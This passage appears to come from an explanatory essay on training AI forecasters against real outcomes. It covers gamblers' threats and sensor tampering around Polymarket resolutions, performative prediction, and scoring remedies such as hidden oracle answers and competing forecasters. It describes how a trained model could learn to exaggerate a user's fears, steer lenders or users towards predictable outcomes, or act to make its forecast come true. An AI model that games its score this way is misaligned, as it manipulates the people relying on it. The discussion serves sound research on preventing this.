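Correcting for a judge's errors works only if the error rates used are right for the claim being judged. A judge may be more lenient towards claims that flatter the user, and a single correction based on average error rates would then leave some of the agreement bias in place.

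Random fact-checks reward honest reports only if the developer ignores the judge's verdict on unchecked answers. If the model thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being true and a 60% chance of being judged true, and facts determine the score for 5% of answers while the judge's verdict determines the rest, its best report is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.6, or 58.5%. Scoring only the checked answers makes 30% the best report, but the model then needs 20 times as many answers to get the same number of scores.

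### Threats to a reporter and a suspicious temperature

Some people who bet on prediction markets will go to great lengths to influence how a question resolves. On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a missile landed in woodland near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported the impact. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The rules excluded intercepted missiles, so anyone who had bet "no" would lose unless the explosion had come from falling debris.

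*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers first emailed Fabian to ask for a correction. Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree to one. A gambler offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Finally, Fabian received threats on WhatsApp from someone who said the report would cost them $900,000. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) quotes one of these messages, which the newspaper reviewed. Fabian left the report unchanged and went to the police, who began investigating. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

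According to Euronews (2026), Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. Someone is suspected of tampering with it. On 6 April, its reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes, while other sources showed different figures, and one user made a profit of almost €30,000. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the reading jumped again on 15 April, and that a trader who had bet $119 made $21,398. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the second spike.

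Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service, Météo-France, examined the data, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. In late April, the police were still investigating, and the popular theory that someone had used a hairdryer was only a rumour. If the suspicion of tampering is right, influencing this resolution cost very little money.

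Developers already train models on similar questions. *FutureWorld*, the daily forecasting system built by Han and colleagues, included a question about Dallas's highest temperature. Its models could search the web but could not tamper with a temperature sensor. Tampering by gamblers would still affect the models' rewards, though a few false readings among thousands of questions would probably do little harm. A targeted attack could do more harm, for example if a company corrupted the data used to settle questions about its own products. Using several independent sources makes this harder. The median reading from several weather stations would hardly have changed when one sensor in Paris jumped.

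Market prices can also be manipulated, which matters if a developer uses them as training targets, as Levy did. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes an apparently fake poll from 2017 that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then finished the day at 70. Scoring a model against the lowest price would have rewarded it for treating the poll as real.

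### Forecasts that change the event

Performative prediction is forecasting in which the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an assistant publishes a probability q that a shop will close within a year. Lenders read it, and the more pessimistic it is, the less willing they are to lend. As a result, the chance of closure becomes

P = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The only self-consistent forecast is 50%, because publishing it makes the chance of closure 50%. If the assistant publishes 100%, the chance is 90%, and if it publishes 0%, the chance is 10%. The expected Brier loss is

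(q − P)² + P(1 − P) = 0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q).

This comes to 0.1 for a forecast of 0% or 100% and 0.25 for the honest, self-consistent forecast, which is the worst expected score possible.

The usual argument for honesty fails here because the forecaster can change P(1 − P), the part of the loss due to the event's unpredictability. Publishing 100% reduces that part from 0.25 to 0.09 and adds an error of only 0.01. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, identify this as the reason forecasters benefit from making events more predictable.

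The score in this example is the same whether the shop almost certainly closes or almost certainly survives, so a small initial bias can decide which outcome training favours. If a pessimistic user has moved the model's forecast of closure from 50% to 55%, moving it further towards 100% improves the score. The assistant can therefore learn to exaggerate the user's fear and help make it come true.

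As with advice, whether training has this effect depends on how the developer collects outcomes. If each forecast in a GRPO group goes to different lenders and gets its own outcome, training pushes the forecasts towards 0% or 100%. If the developer publishes one randomly chosen forecast and scores the whole group on the outcome that follows, training pushes the forecasts towards 50%.

Repeatedly fitting a model to observed frequencies also leads to the honest forecast. If the model first publishes 90%, 82% of such shops close. If it then publishes 82%, about 76% close, and further rounds lower the figure to 70% and eventually towards 50%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that several training methods of this kind reach self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. These methods treat the outcomes as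 fixed while adjusting the forecast, so they never reward a forecast for changing those outcomes.

If a forecaster takes into account how its forecast influences the outcome, switching to another proper scoring rule isn't enough to keep it honest. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. When they modelled the influence as varying randomly and smoothly, the best-scoring forecast was almost never self-consistent, excluding forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

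The distortion depends on how much the forecast influences the event. Suppose a one-point increase in the forecast raises the event's probability by 0.1 points, and the self-consistent forecast is 80%. Under the Brier score, the best report is about 84%. If the effect is only 0.01 points, the best report is about 80.3%. A forecast of a national election given in a private chat should therefore have almost no distortion. A forecast of whether the user will finish a course could be distorted much more, because the user may give up after hearing a low number.

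For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as the developer likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A person might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. A model trained this way could become much worse at forecasting events with a probability near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes another class of rules that discourages manipulation, in a model of yes/no questions with audits.

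Even an honest forecast can do harm if it influences the outcome it predicts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing any of them makes a run exactly that likely. The 10% forecast leaves the bank fairly safe and the 90% forecast probably destroys it, but both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so a rule that rewards only accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the 10% forecast.

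### Keeping the forecast from affecting its own score

One remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes hiding a small random share of a model's answers from everyone. An automatic system scores the hidden answers once the outcome is known. People can read the other answers, but those earn no reward. The model therefore does best to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and it gains nothing by persuading readers. Training on past questions gives the same protection, because nobody involved in the event could have read the forecast.

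Scoring a model only on hidden forecasts can still leave its published forecasts wrong. Suppose a shop has a 30% chance of closing if the forecast stays hidden. The model will forecast 30%, but publishing that number raises the chance to 34%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because publication changed the profits.

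A warning is often more useful when it forecasts what would happen if no warning were given. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to prevent them. A warning that a shop will run out of cash is valuable if the owner acts on it and the shop survives.

The method also has practical drawbacks. The model learns only from hidden answers, so hiding 1% of them leaves 99% without feedback. The developer can't ask a second copy the same question and read its answer, because the first copy might then predict a world in which people had read the second copy's forecast. If the question is whether a treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment when the answer is hidden. The automatic scoring system has to be secure, since the model might otherwise gain by manipulating it instead.

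Another option is to ask what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government introduces social distancing if the forecast chance of a COVID-19 outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90% prevents the outbreak and one of 20% allows it to happen. But the forecaster can correctly predict an outbreak without distancing and no outbreak with it.

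The assistant could give two probabilities for the shop, one if the bank renews its loan and one if it doesn't. This works if the forecast affects the shop only through the bank's decision, but fails if customers also read it and stay away. Giving two probabilities also brings back the incentive to steer people towards the more predictable choice, as with the two grants. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scores can't remove that incentive in general.

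They suggest scoring only the forecast's error and leaving out the event's unpredictability. If the assistant gives the same forecast q for n comparable shops and a fraction f of them close, the developer can estimate the squared error as

(f − q)² − f(1 − f) / (n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in f. On average, a forecast of 100% scores 0.01 and the self-consistent forecast of 50% scores zero, so the honest forecast gets the better score. But the method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each forecast, and many events happen only once. If the developer groups dissimilar shops together, the assistant can also get a perfect average score by giving every shop the group's overall closure rate, without distinguishing strong shops from weak ones.

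Hudson's remedy for steered advice, which is to have forecasters compete, can also remove the benefit of making a single event predictable. Suppose two forecasters each report a probability that the shop will close, the developer publishes the average, and each forecaster's reward is the other's Brier loss minus its own. If both say 100%, both rewards are zero. If one switches to 50%, the published forecast becomes 75%, the chance of closure becomes 70%, and that forecaster's expected loss is 0.05 lower than the other's. In this example, 50% is the best report whatever the other forecaster says.

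Hudson tested competition using small networks in a simulated environment, where a user chose among eight actions after seeing the forecasts. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action by steering the user towards predictable actions, but their accuracy across all the actions fell. Competing models kept improving on both measures, and their users made better choices. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model also corrected learned manipulation faster than training that ignored the forecast's influence.

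These remedies deal with influence that comes from the forecast itself, but they don't stop an agent from taking other actions to change the outcome. An agent that can email the bank could forecast that the shop will close, discourage the bank from lending, and score well even if nobody reads the forecast. Arun considers using such models only for forecasting, but notes that this could severely limit their usefulness. For a general assistant, a developer could instead train on past events and on live events the assistant can't influence, and have a separate model forecast how the assistant's own actions will turn out.
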